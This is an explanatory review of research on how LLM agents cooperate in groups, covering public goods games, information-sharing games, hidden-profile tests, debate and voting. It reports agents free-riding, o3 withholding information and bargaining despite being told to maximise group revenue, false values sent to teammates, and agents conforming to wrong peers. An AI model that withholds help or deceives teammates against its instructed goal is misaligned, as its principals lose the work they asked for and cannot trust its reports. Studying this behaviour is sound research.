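Free-riding also spread in repeated games. Li and Shirado mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. In groups with two of each, about 57% of the agents contributed at the start and fewer than half by the end. GPT-4o gave less as it played with agents that held back, while o1 gave somewhat more. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. Four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points after ten rounds, compared with 740 for four o1 agents.

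*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the closest update for 2026 models. It covers 25 models and 38 games, but not the game with sanctions. In the cooperation games, which include three public goods games and the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability, size or generation. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without its thinking mode and 26.5% with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rates with and without thinking were within a percentage point of each other.

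That is strong evidence against a general rule that reasoning destroys cooperation. The ranking of models is less certain, because most of the larger models played only against scripted opponents, once per pairing, while most of the smaller ones also played one another. The opponent's behavior can greatly change how often a model cooperates. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected.

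### What the agents were trying to do

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the agents no goal, not even to maximise their own gain, and take the results to show how cooperative each model inherently is. But their prompts explained how to calculate an individual payoff, showed the agent its running total and rank, and asked it to reason deeply about "the best strategy to follow moving forward". An agent with a personal score and no instructions about the group could easily take "best" to mean best for its own payoff.

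The agents' written reasons suggest that most of them took it that way. The researchers had GPT-4o sort these reasons into 15 kinds. When choosing an institution, both the models whose cooperation grew and o1-mini, whose cooperation collapsed, gave economic reasons 94.5% of the time, chiefly raising their own payoff. They differed in how they thought they could raise it. When deciding how much to contribute, the cooperative models argued for building cooperation in 91.5% of explanations and for free-riding in 0.1%. For o1-mini, the figures were 28.1% and 28.3%.

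In one example, o1-mini noted that its institution had no way to enforce contributions, so "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct for a single round. Llama-3.3-70B wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. That is wrong for a single round, because it would get only 4.6 tokens back from the pot for the 20 it contributed. It also mentioned, more plausibly, that a large contribution might attract rewards. Some apparent generosity in ordinary models may therefore be an arithmetic mistake that reasoning corrects. However, a model's written reasons may not reflect what produced its decision, and one pair of examples cannot show how common the mistake was.

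Changing the incentives should help to separate these explanations. When the researchers raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, o1-mini's average contribution fell further, to 1.4 tokens. But in a group of seven, this raises an agent's return on each token it contributes only from 0.23 to 0.36, and a selfish agent should keep its tokens unless the return exceeds 1. A test that separates the explanations would need a multiplier above 7.

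A change of wording may have had a larger effect. When the researchers retold the rules as a story about a community project, with "investments" in place of contributions, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46%. They conclude that the framing did not significantly change the model's behaviour. The drop of a third comes from a single run, but it seems large enough to follow up.

### Noticing free-riders and correcting them

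In the sanctions game, members of the sanctioning institution see every contribution, so spotting a free-rider takes no skill. Agents differ in whether they will accept a cost to punish one. Li and Shirado gave models the chance to punish a player who had behaved selfishly towards someone else, at a cost to themselves. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. Li and Shirado describe o1 as withdrawing from both contributing and enforcing. Not all other developers' models showed this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 punished in every trial, slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3.

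Heo and colleagues planted three kinds of troublemaker in their cooking teams. One broke its promises, one took over others' jobs and one put things in the wrong place, but none withheld effort. Teammates named the culprit in at least 88% of episodes and still often failed to recover.

### A resource that can run out

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the idea that cleverer models cooperate less. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Piatti and colleagues, introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake. Each agent decides how much to take, and if the group takes too much, the resource collapses for good. Stronger models sustained it better. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues summarise the failures by saying that smaller models depleted the resource "despite good intentions".

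The two results can both be right. In the public goods game, every agent gets 20 fresh tokens each round however little anyone gave before, so giving little does an agent no harm later unless the others react. Overfishing leaves less for everyone later, including the agent that does it. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to 100. Five agents that take 10 tonnes each month can continue all year and finish with 120 tonnes each. If they take 20 each, the lake is empty after a month and each ends up with only 20. Even a purely selfish agent therefore has a reason to limit its catch, provided that it looks beyond the first month and expects the others to limit theirs.

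Foresight therefore helps agents in GovSim in a way that it does not in the public goods game. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt, tried in GovSim, that supplies this foresight by warning each agent, as it decides how much to take, that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. That could help an agent that has not worked out the consequences, but the same kind of warning would give o1-mini no new information about the pot. GovSim also appeared before OpenAI released o1, so it compared stronger and weaker ordinary models.

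### Playing against copies

Teams of AI agents often consist of copies of one model, which could change the incentive to free-ride. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used a two-player game of 20 rounds. Each player receives 10 points a round, and the software multiplies the players' combined contributions by 1.6 and splits the result equally, so a player normally gets back 0.8 points for each point it contributes. But if a player is certain that its opponent will make the same choice, it can expect the opponent to match each point. Its return is then 1.6 points, so even a selfish player should contribute.

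The researchers told models that they were playing either "another AI agent" or themselves. In the first two studies, the claim that they were playing themselves was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The researchers also varied the goal. One prompt told the model to prioritise collective welfare, another to maximise its own payoff, and a neutral one gave only the rules.

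In the first study, when both players had the selfish prompt, they contributed an average of 2.0 to 3.3 points more if they believed they were playing against themselves. When both had the collective prompt, they contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less under the same belief. Long and Teplica are unsure of the cause, but suggest that the models may have become wary of defection.

Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons before each decision and stopped repeating the rules every round. They had noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes treated the repetition as suspicious, and in one game it remarked on the seventh reminder. They say that the differences survived in a weaker form. For two selfish players, little of the original effect remained. The average change was at most 0.6 points, and it was negative in two of the four models. Because they made all three changes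 at once, it is unclear whether the reminders caused the original effect or whether models need to write out their reasons before the opponent's identity influences them.

In a third study, four real copies of the same model played together. Telling the models this raised contributions by up to about 2.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective prompt and for Qwen3 with the selfish prompt. It made no significant difference to GPT-4o, and Llama 4 contributed less with the selfish prompt. A designer could not predict from these results whether telling agents that they are playing with copies of themselves would raise or lower contributions.

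### When the goal belongs to the whole group

A shared objective can remove the private payoff. If every agent in the seven-player game aimed to maximise the group's total earnings, each token contributed to the pot would add 0.6 to that total, whatever the others did. The agent that calculated most reliably would then contribute everything, so better reasoning should help the group. o1-mini's free-riding is therefore poor evidence that reasoning models will shirk in a team whose members have no individual scores.

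Telling an agent to care about the group while still showing it an individual score is a weaker measure. Long and Teplica's collective prompt, which did this, had mixed results. GPT-4o kept its contributions steady or raised them, regardless of how its opponent played, and four Qwen3 agents settled at about 8 points out of 10. But in the second study, Llama 4 cut its contribution in the last round whichever prompt it was given. That is the right move for an agent that wants points for itself, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. It is a mistake for a pair told to prioritise mutual benefit, because each point held back lowers their combined score by 0.6.

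Contributing is also far easier in these games than in real work. An agent in a game contributes by writing down a number, and every token has the same known value. An agent in a coding team has to find something useful to do, judge whether a teammate is already doing it, and do the work correctly. Its position is closer to that of the small models that emptied the lake despite trying to cooperate than to that of o1-mini.

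## Agents that withhold information they could share for free

In a public goods game, an agent keeps the tokens it doesn't contribute. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game in which an agent gains nothing by withholding information, and they instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Groups of some models still left many requests for information unanswered.

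Each agent in the game earns revenue only from the tasks it submits. Sending information to a teammate doesn't change the sender's revenue, so a self-interested agent would have no reason either to send it or to withhold it. The only reason to send it is the instruction in the prompt. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch between an agent's instructions and its own payoff the "instruction-utility gap".

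### One task from request to submission

Ten copies of one model work for 20 rounds in a fictional company. Each agent starts with a different ten of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task requires four pieces chosen at random. A completed task earns $10,000. A public directory lists who holds each piece, messages are free and unlimited, and a sender keeps a copy of whatever it sends. An agent can also send a false value, which halves the recipient's revenue from a task that uses it and costs the sender nothing.

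Suppose an agent holds one of the four pieces a task needs. On its turn in round 1, it looks up the other three in the directory and asks the holders for them. They reply on their own turns. In round 2 the agent submits the task and receives a new one, but it has already written its actions for that turn, so it can't ask for the new pieces until round 3. Each task therefore takes two rounds. Ten agents with two tasks each complete 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly more because copies spread and agents need fewer requests later.

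This ceiling is probably too high for agents that send their own requests and replies. The agents move in a random order each round, so an agent that has already moved can't answer a new request until the next round. If it then moves after the agent that asked, the task takes three rounds. By a rough calculation from the published rules, about half of the early tasks would take three rounds even if every agent cooperated, and the practical limit would be nearer 160 than 200.

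### Results for eight models

Yadav and colleagues ran each of eight models five times. In the table below, the share of requests answered counts only truthful replies. It can exceed 100% because agents sometimes send information nobody requested. The next column gives the share of tasks that agents submitted once they held all four pieces.

| Model | Tasks completed | Share of ceiling | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted | Gini |
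|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.8% | 0.035 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 89.7% | 0.078 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4% | 94.6% | 95.4% | 0.075 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 89.6% | 0.110 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 95.1% | 0.133 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 30.5% | 65.9% | 67.9% | 0.217 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 44.6% | 0.206 |
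| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 5.8% | 77.0% | 11.0% | 0.443 |

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the completed tasks fall among the ten agents, from 0 if all complete the same number to nearly 1 if one agent completes them all. GPT-4.1-mini's high coefficient of 0.443 is about what chance would produce if the group's roughly 12 completed tasks were divided among ten agents at random. The 34 tasks that o3 completed were spread more evenly than chance would predict, with a coefficient of 0.206 in the table compared with about 0.27 by chance. The groups therefore show no sign of a few agents doing most of the work. However, the coefficient doesn't measure who helped others, so an agent that never answered a request could still have completed an average number of tasks.

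o3 is a stronger model than o3-mini on most tests, yet it completed a third as many tasks. Yadav and colleagues compared all eight models' results with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.16). With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. So the experiment can't support a claim that more capable models cooperate less, and it can't rule out that they cooperate considerably more. All eight date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

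Doubling the team to 20 agents doubled the maximum number of tasks it could complete, to about 400. Most models completed a similar or slightly smaller share of that maximum. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 79% to 73%, and o3-mini from 50% to 47%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell further, from 65% to 51%, and DeepSeek-R1 completed no more tasks with 20 agents than with ten. Yadav and colleagues appear to have compared two different measures when they reported a much larger drop for o3-mini, from 95.4% of ready tasks submitted to 46.8%. The second figure equals its 187 completed tasks divided by 400, and the figures for every other model they tested with 20 agents match the same calculation.

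### Automating requests or replies

A group of agents may complete few tasks because its members won't share information, or because they fail to request the right pieces or submit on time. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requests each missing piece from every agent listed as holding it, and the agents only decide whether to reply and when to submit. The researchers interpret a low score in this version as a failure of cooperation. In the other, software answers every request truthfully and the agents only decide what to request and when to submit, so a low score suggests a failure of competence.

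| Model | Baseline | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

With automatic replies, o3 reached 94.9% of the ceiling, so it can clearly work out what to request and when to submit. With automatic requests, it reached only 15.2%, about the same as with no automation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, nearly tripled its output with automatic requests, but did slightly worse with automatic replies than with no automation.

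Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini mainly fail to cooperate. o3 and o3-mini have almost equal scores on the measure meant to isolate cooperation, so something else must explain the large difference between them in the baseline.

### Did o3-mini withhold information?

The diagnosis that agents are unwilling to share fits o3-mini badly. In the baseline, its agents answered 94.6% of requests. Automating the requests only relieved the agents of making them, yet the number of tasks they completed fell from 103 to 35. If the agents were unwilling to share, they should not have done so much better when they had to ask each other for information.

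The agents replied less often once the requests were automatic, but they still answered 76.5% of them. DeepSeek-R1 answered only 52% in the baseline, yet it completed 94 tasks. When the software took over GPT-5-mini's requests, its reply rate rose from 45% to 65%, but its output halved.

The number of requests is another possible explanation. Multiplying messages per task by completed tasks suggests that o3-mini's agents exchanged about 450 messages in a baseline run and about 800 with automatic requests. With automatic requests, they also submitted only 61% of the tasks that were ready, down from 95%, although submitting was one of the two jobs they had left. Crowded prompts are a more likely cause of this drop than unwillingness to help teammates, because the agents were failing to submit their own finished work.

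The flood of messages can't explain everything either. GPT-5-mini's groups exchanged about as many messages as before and still did much worse, while Gemini 2.5 Flash handled automatic requests well. If o3-mini's agents had submitted every ready task, they would have completed about 58, still far fewer than in the baseline, although leaving a task unsubmitted also delays the next one. Some of the remaining loss may come from wasted replies. The software sends a request to every holder of a piece, so several agents may answer with the same piece while another request goes unanswered. Recording how long each piece took to arrive would show whether this happened.

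Withholding is only part of the problem, even for o3. Its agents submitted 45% of their ready tasks in the baseline and all of them when replies were automatic. Having to answer teammates, or the negotiations that came with it, apparently also distracted the agents from their own tasks.

### What the agents wrote

The scaffold required every agent to explain its strategy in a field its teammates couldn't see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They excluded phrases such as "wait for", because an agent may simply be waiting for a reply. They found the remaining phrases in 39.3% of o3's entries, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and 2.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. No other model exceeded 0.3%.

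The figure for o3-mini was 0.1%. The o3-mini runs in this analysis averaged only 27 tasks, so they can't all be the baseline runs. But if the o3-mini agents were deliberately withholding information, the evidence should be easiest to find in runs that went so badly. The private thoughts therefore support the diagnosis for o3 and, to some extent, GPT-5-mini, but not for o3-mini.

o3 often treated information as something to trade. One entry described a piece as "a great bargaining chip", and words such as "leverage" and "trade" appeared 27 times per 1,000 words, compared with once for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an example of an agent's prompt from the middle of a game, a teammate urgently requests a customer analysis and the agent replies by asking what it can offer in exchange. The scaffold also shows agents their old messages and private thoughts again each round, which may help a habit of bargaining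 to persist.

Bargaining can make sense for an agent that wants to maximize its own revenue if its teammates will share only in exchange for something. Sending one piece of information doesn't affect the sender's revenue, but a reputation for giving information away might. A group that wants the highest total revenue has no reason to let its members bargain, because every refusal delays a task and saves nothing.

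Yadav and colleagues conclude that these failures come from deliberate strategy rather than misunderstanding. One of the o3 entries they quote casts doubt on that: "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." This reasoning is mistaken, because an agent keeps a copy of any piece it sends. The mistake is understandable because the prompt, as printed, uses the word "transfer" for the send action and never mentions that the sender keeps a copy. An agent could notice that pieces it had sent were still on its list, but one that didn't may have thought that sharing a piece meant losing it. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that senders keep a copy would test whether this misunderstanding contributed to the withholding.

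### A protocol, a bonus and less information

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes. The first added a short protocol to the prompt, with instructions to request everything needed, send information to those who asked and submit each task as soon as it was ready. The second paid the sender $1,000, or 10% of the value of a task, for each piece of information it shared. The third hid the other agents' revenue and the public system messages. The table gives the number of tasks completed, with the change from the baseline in brackets.

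| Model | Baseline | Protocol | Sharing bonus | Hidden progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 (+2%) | 162.8 (+1%) | 161.8 (+1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 (+6%) | 125.8 (−5%) | 112.2 (−15%) |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 (+25%) | 123.0 (+20%) | 133.0 (+29%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 (+78%) | 137.3 (+47%) | 118.0 (+26%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 (+99%) | 137.3 (+75%) | 117.1 (+49%) |
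| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 (+21%) | 68.2 (+10%) | 64.4 (+4%) |
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 (+83%) | 100.0 (+191%) | 42.0 (+22%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 (+64%) | 14.2 (+20%) | 25.2 (+114%) |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as expected if o3 had been withholding information when sharing it earned nothing. Even with the bonus, o3 completed only half as many tasks as the ceiling. The bonus was also larger than it sounds, because it was 10% per piece and an agent typically lacks three or four of the pieces for a new task. Its teammates could together earn $3,000 to $4,000 by helping with a task worth $10,000.

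According to Yadav and colleagues, the protocol helps models that lack competence, while the bonus helps those that won't cooperate. The results for o3 fit this explanation, but GPT-5-mini, which they class as uncooperative in their decomposition, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. One reason may be that the protocol also tells agents to send information when asked. That instruction would make the duty clear to an agent that had read "cooperate" as permission to negotiate, so an improvement under the protocol doesn't show that the agent lacked skill.

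The protocol is the more attractive remedy for a designer. It raised the output of every model, adds almost no overhead, and doesn't require anyone to decide what a message is worth. It also brought DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini to around 160 tasks, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores in all four columns and to the practical limit estimated above. The size of DeepSeek-R1's gain is uncertain, however. It reached 76% and 68% of the ceiling in separate games of 10 and 30 rounds without the protocol, so its 46% in the 20-round baseline may have been unusually low.

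Hiding the other agents' progress had mixed effects. Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing rivals' revenue made some models competitive, while Claude Sonnet 4 relied on it to coordinate. But the change also removed each agent's private thoughts from earlier rounds, so an agent may have stopped bargaining because it could no longer see its rivals' revenue, or simply because it could no longer see its own plan to bargain. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, because its results varied widely between runs.

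### When nobody knows what to ask for

In this game, an agent can look up who has the piece it needs in the directory. In most real teams, an agent may not know that a crucial fact exists, and the agent that holds it may not know that the others lack it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test of this situation, which psychologists call a hidden profile.

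Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know that candidate A has more experience and better references, but only one knows that A falsely claimed a qualification. The group will choose B if it pools its information, but A if it discusses only what everyone already knows. *Consilience* (2026) traces this setup to experiments by Stasser and Titus in 1985, and cites a 2012 meta-analysis of studies with people. In those studies, groups spent much more of their discussion on information that all members had than on information that only one had, and they found the right answer less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

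A test of this kind needs evidence that the facts are enough to identify the correct choice and that the agents must combine them to do so. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) suggests two checks. One agent with all the facts should choose correctly at least 80% of the time, and agents with only their own facts should choose correctly no more than about 20% of the time before they talk.

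Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each of several Claude models. In each episode, a group of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as investments or properties, and then voted. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, but for most models, groups gave the better option a majority in only 17% to 36% of episodes. Random voting would do about as well or better, at 31% if a majority means at least three of the four votes. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 were the exception and chose correctly in about 85% of episodes.

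Anthropic takes this as evidence that performance rises with a model's intelligence. This is consistent with the weak link between capability and output in the game where agents lose nothing by sharing. An agent in that game receives a request for a named piece and only has to send it. In a hidden-profile task, an agent has to realise that its fact is decisive, volunteer it and keep arguing for it after the others have agreed on something else, and its teammates have to change their minds. A stronger model could be better at each of these steps without being any more willing to share.

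A wrong vote therefore doesn't prove that anyone withheld information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three possible faults: the message format may lose something essential, an agent may fail to send the relevant evidence, or the recipient may misuse it. The last seems to be common. *Silo-Bench* (2026) covers 1,620 experiments on tasks in which information was divided among agents. The agents exchanged information actively but consistently failed to combine what they had gathered, so encouraging them to share more would do little to help.

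Agents may also hide their disagreement while sharing their facts. To detect this, *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) has each agent give a private answer that the other agents don't see, give the group a public answer, and share at most one of its own documents. A researcher can then distinguish an agent that believes the group's wrong answer from one that knows the answer is wrong but goes along with it.

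Telling agents to take a lone dissenter more seriously might help with hidden profiles, but it would also make them easier to deceive. Anthropic tested this danger separately by having an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent wasn't warned that a scout might be unreliable, but it could catch the liar by comparing reports. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy at choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can learn to take a lone dissenter seriously without believing every report.

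## Debates and votes: what each added agent contributes

In a debate or a vote, all the agents usually get the same question and often run on the same model. An added agent then brings no new facts, unlike a member of a hidden-profile group, and it may just repeat an answer the group already has.

Voting improves on a single answer only if the voters make different mistakes. Suppose each agent is right about 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time. If the agents always give the same answer, the majority is right 60% of the time, no matter how many vote.

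Copies of a model often make the same choice without any pressure to agree, and this can happen even when no agent is idling or copying another. When Anthropic started 30 agents simultaneously on one model and asked them to build a game, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on shared code) called "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents could build anything impressive and could discuss it with each other, yet more than half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, scaffold and context, so those that share all three tend to act alike.

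### Effective team size

Pollsters face a similar problem when they interview several people from one household, whose opinions tend to agree. Bertalanič and Fortuna borrow a correction from survey statistics to calculate effective team size, the number of independent agents that would do as well as the actual team:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two members' answers. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. The formula comes from the variance of the average of N votes. When votes are independent, errors partly cancel, and the variance is proportional to 1/N. Shared errors don't cancel, so correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, and the team is only as reliable as a group of independent voters smaller by the same factor.

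With ρ = 0.6, ten agents are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth about 1.66. Adding more agents can't raise this above 1/ρ, which is about 1.67.

One way to estimate ρ is to take the share of agent pairs that give the same answer. In Anthropic's game, the 18 agents that chose the same branch name make up 153 of the 435 possible pairs, so ρ is at least 0.35, even if the other 12 names were all different. By this measure, the 30 agents' choices had the variety of fewer than three independent ones.

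### Thirty agents in debate

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran their main experiments on three small open models, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 agents. They used three sets of questions: MMLU-Hard (724 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as college physics and formal logic), GSM-Hard (1,017 word problems with numerical answers) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading its teammates' answers. The team's answer was the most common final answer.

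Accuracy might rise because the agents reconsider the question, not because they read each other's answers. To separate these effects, the researchers ran a self-correction control with the same number of agents and revisions as the debate, in which each agent saw its own previous answer instead of its teammates'. This control used far fewer tokens than the debate. In another control, agents saw answers to unrelated questions that were about as long as the messages in a debate.

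The table gives the results for 30 Qwen2.5 agents with 7 billion parameters:

| Questions | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, self-correction | Effective size, debate | Effective size, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 57.9% | 58.7% | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 26.4% | 28.2% | 1.79 | 6.10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 31.8% | 31.3% | 1.15 | 1.29 |

Debate scored slightly lower than self-correction on MMLU-Hard and GSM-Hard and slightly higher on GPQA Diamond, but all three differences are small enough to be due to chance. On GSM-Hard, both methods raised accuracy from about 10% to more than 26%, so the gain seems to come from revising an answer rather than discussing it.

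On GSM-Hard, the self-correcting team had more than three times the effective size of the debating team but was barely more accurate. The effective sizes in the table measure how varied the answers are, and members can give many different wrong answers to a numerical problem. If ρ instead measures whether members tend to be right or wrong on the same problems, the formula gives effective sizes of about 1.4 for self-correction and 1.1 for debate, which are a better guide to what another vote adds.

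A small effective size doesn't always mean the agents worked badly, because agents that all answer correctly also agree. For example, a reasoning version of Qwen3 answered 87% of the MMLU-Hard questions correctly by itself, and five copies in debate had an effective size of 1.02, which is a reason to run one copy instead of five.

On MMLU-Hard, most of the redundancy was there before the agents communicated. Their first answers already had a correlation of 0.97. On GSM-Hard the correlation started at 0.51, and debate raised it to 0.78. Bertalanič and Fortuna model this convergence by assuming that each answer an agent reads removes a fixed fraction of the remaining disagreement:

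ρ after debate ≈ 1 − (1 − ρ before) × (1 − a)^(k × rounds)

Here k is the number of teammates whose answers an agent reads in each round, and a is the fraction of disagreement that each answer removes. Reading two teammates over six rounds should therefore have the same effect as reading four over three rounds. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, those two schedules led to correlations of 0.66 and 0.69. Results matched less closely when agents read only a few answers in total. Limiting how many teammates an agent reads in each round delays agreement, but enough rounds will still produce it.

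The researchers also modelled ρ as falling with team size, using ρ = c × N^(−β), and fitted c and β to teams of two, three and five agents. The fitted curves predicted the effective size of teams of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5.5% for Qwen and 12% for Llama. A developer can therefore use a few small trials to judge whether a large team of copies would be worth running.

### The comparison with human groups

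To put debates and human groups on one scale, Bertalanič and Fortuna also fitted a formula from social psychology for efficiency per member:

R(N) = N^(t−1)

If a group of N members produces N^t times as much as one member alone, a t of 1 means each member contributes as much in the group as alone, and a t of 0 means the whole group produces no more than one member. Data from Latane and colleagues' experiment, in which students shouted in groups, fit a t of 0.49. At that value, each member of a group of six contributes 40% of their solo output, and the group produces as much as 2.4 individuals working alone. Debates on GSM-Hard fit a t of 0.13, so each of six agents contributes 21% of its solo output, and the team produces as much as 1.3 agents working alone.

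| | Human groups | Debates between agents |
|---|---|---|
| t | 0.49 to 0.90 | 0.13 or less |
| ρ | 0.02 to 0.35 | 0.56 to 0.85 |

The two columns measure different things, so the much larger losses for agents don't show that agents lose more from working in groups than people do. The rope and shouting studies measured how much force or noise a group produced, while the debate figures measure how varied the answers were. If six people shouted the same word at full volume, they would show no loss in the shouting study but would count as one person in the debate figures.

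Bertalanič and Fortuna warn that the likeness is a "structural analogy" and do not claim that agents loaf. Their control supports this caution because debating agents were about as accurate as agents that revised alone, which leaves no clear loss of accuracy that reduced effort could explain. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, agents also changed wrong answers to right ones about 18 times as often as the reverse.

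### Does company make a model try less?

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* claims to have found loafing. It tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a puzzle that required linking three facts scattered through system logs to find an identifier. Every prompt began with a wrong identifier. The model always worked alone, but most prompts said that between one and five named AI models would check its answer. When a prompt named two or more checkers, it added that they had all already agreed on the wrong identifier.

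The study tested three models on the puzzle, placing it in background text from three benchmarks. Mentioning one checker without stating its opinion changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. When two checkers agreed on the wrong answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from at least 98% to between 9% and 43%, depending on the background. Gemini's accuracy stayed at or above 59%, and Claude's didn't change.

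These results are good evidence of conformity in some models, but weak evidence of loafing. A bystander effect should grow with the number of bystanders, regardless of their opinions. Testing for it would require a prompt with several checkers who have expressed no opinion. The study had no such prompt and introduced the second checker and the false agreement together. Accuracy mostly recovered with more than two checkers. On prompts with software text, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 23% with two checkers to 37% with five, although the mix of checkers also changed.

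GPT-5.4's written reasoning on those prompts also suggests that it often did the work. With five checkers, it scored 71% for citing the relevant facts but gave the right answer only 37% of the time, so it apparently often found the evidence and then went along with the checkers. But written reasoning isn't a reliable measure of effort. With another background, GPT-5.4 cited almost none of the facts even when the prompt mentioned no checkers, and it still got every answer right.

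The study justifies using imaginary checkers by arguing that messages from real teammates would also reach the model as text. That is reasonable for a study of conformity, although real teammates give reasons and are not always wrong. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), five peers wrote actual answers with reasons, and a sixth agent read them before deciding. The experiments used older models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5.

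With five honest peers, the deciding agent was generally as accurate as it was alone, or slightly more accurate. Most models withstood one or two peers instructed to argue for a wrong answer, but accuracy fell sharply when three of the five did this. The harm therefore came from what the peers wrote, not from their presence. This doesn't rule out loafing altogether, since an agent that copied five honest peers would also score well.

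### When a larger group splits

An added agent should be worth more if it has seen something the others haven't. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) tested this by giving each GPT-4o agent a different fragment of a hidden national flag. In the basic version, software repeatedly picks two agents at random, and one tells the other which country it thinks the flag belongs to. Engelland (2026), who interviewed both researchers, reports in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* that the groups ranged from 4 to 128 agents. Accuracy peaked at 16 agents and then declined.

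The larger groups failed by splitting between countries. Splits became more common as groups grew, while agreement on a wrong country became rarer. In one run with the French flag, four agents had too little evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru. Peru's flag has vertical stripes of red, white and red, so a fragment that shows only red and white fits both flags.

Suppose one fragment in eight can only be French and one in 50 looks distinctly Peruvian. The rest are ambiguous, and agents that hold them believe what others tell them. The chance that at least one agent holds each kind of evidence then changes with the size of the group:

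| Agents | Someone has decisive French evidence | Someone has misleading Peruvian evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 8% |
| 16 | 88% | 28% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 73% |

A group of 16 agents will probably include one that recognises France but none that insists on Peru, while a group of 64 will probably include both, and neither will change its answer. Pavlova and Tanaka's mathematical model is based on this, but they note that it doesn't fully explain the fall in accuracy. If undecided agents were equally ready to believe either side, average accuracy in the model would keep rising with group size. The model reproduces the peak only if undecided agents lean towards one of the countries.

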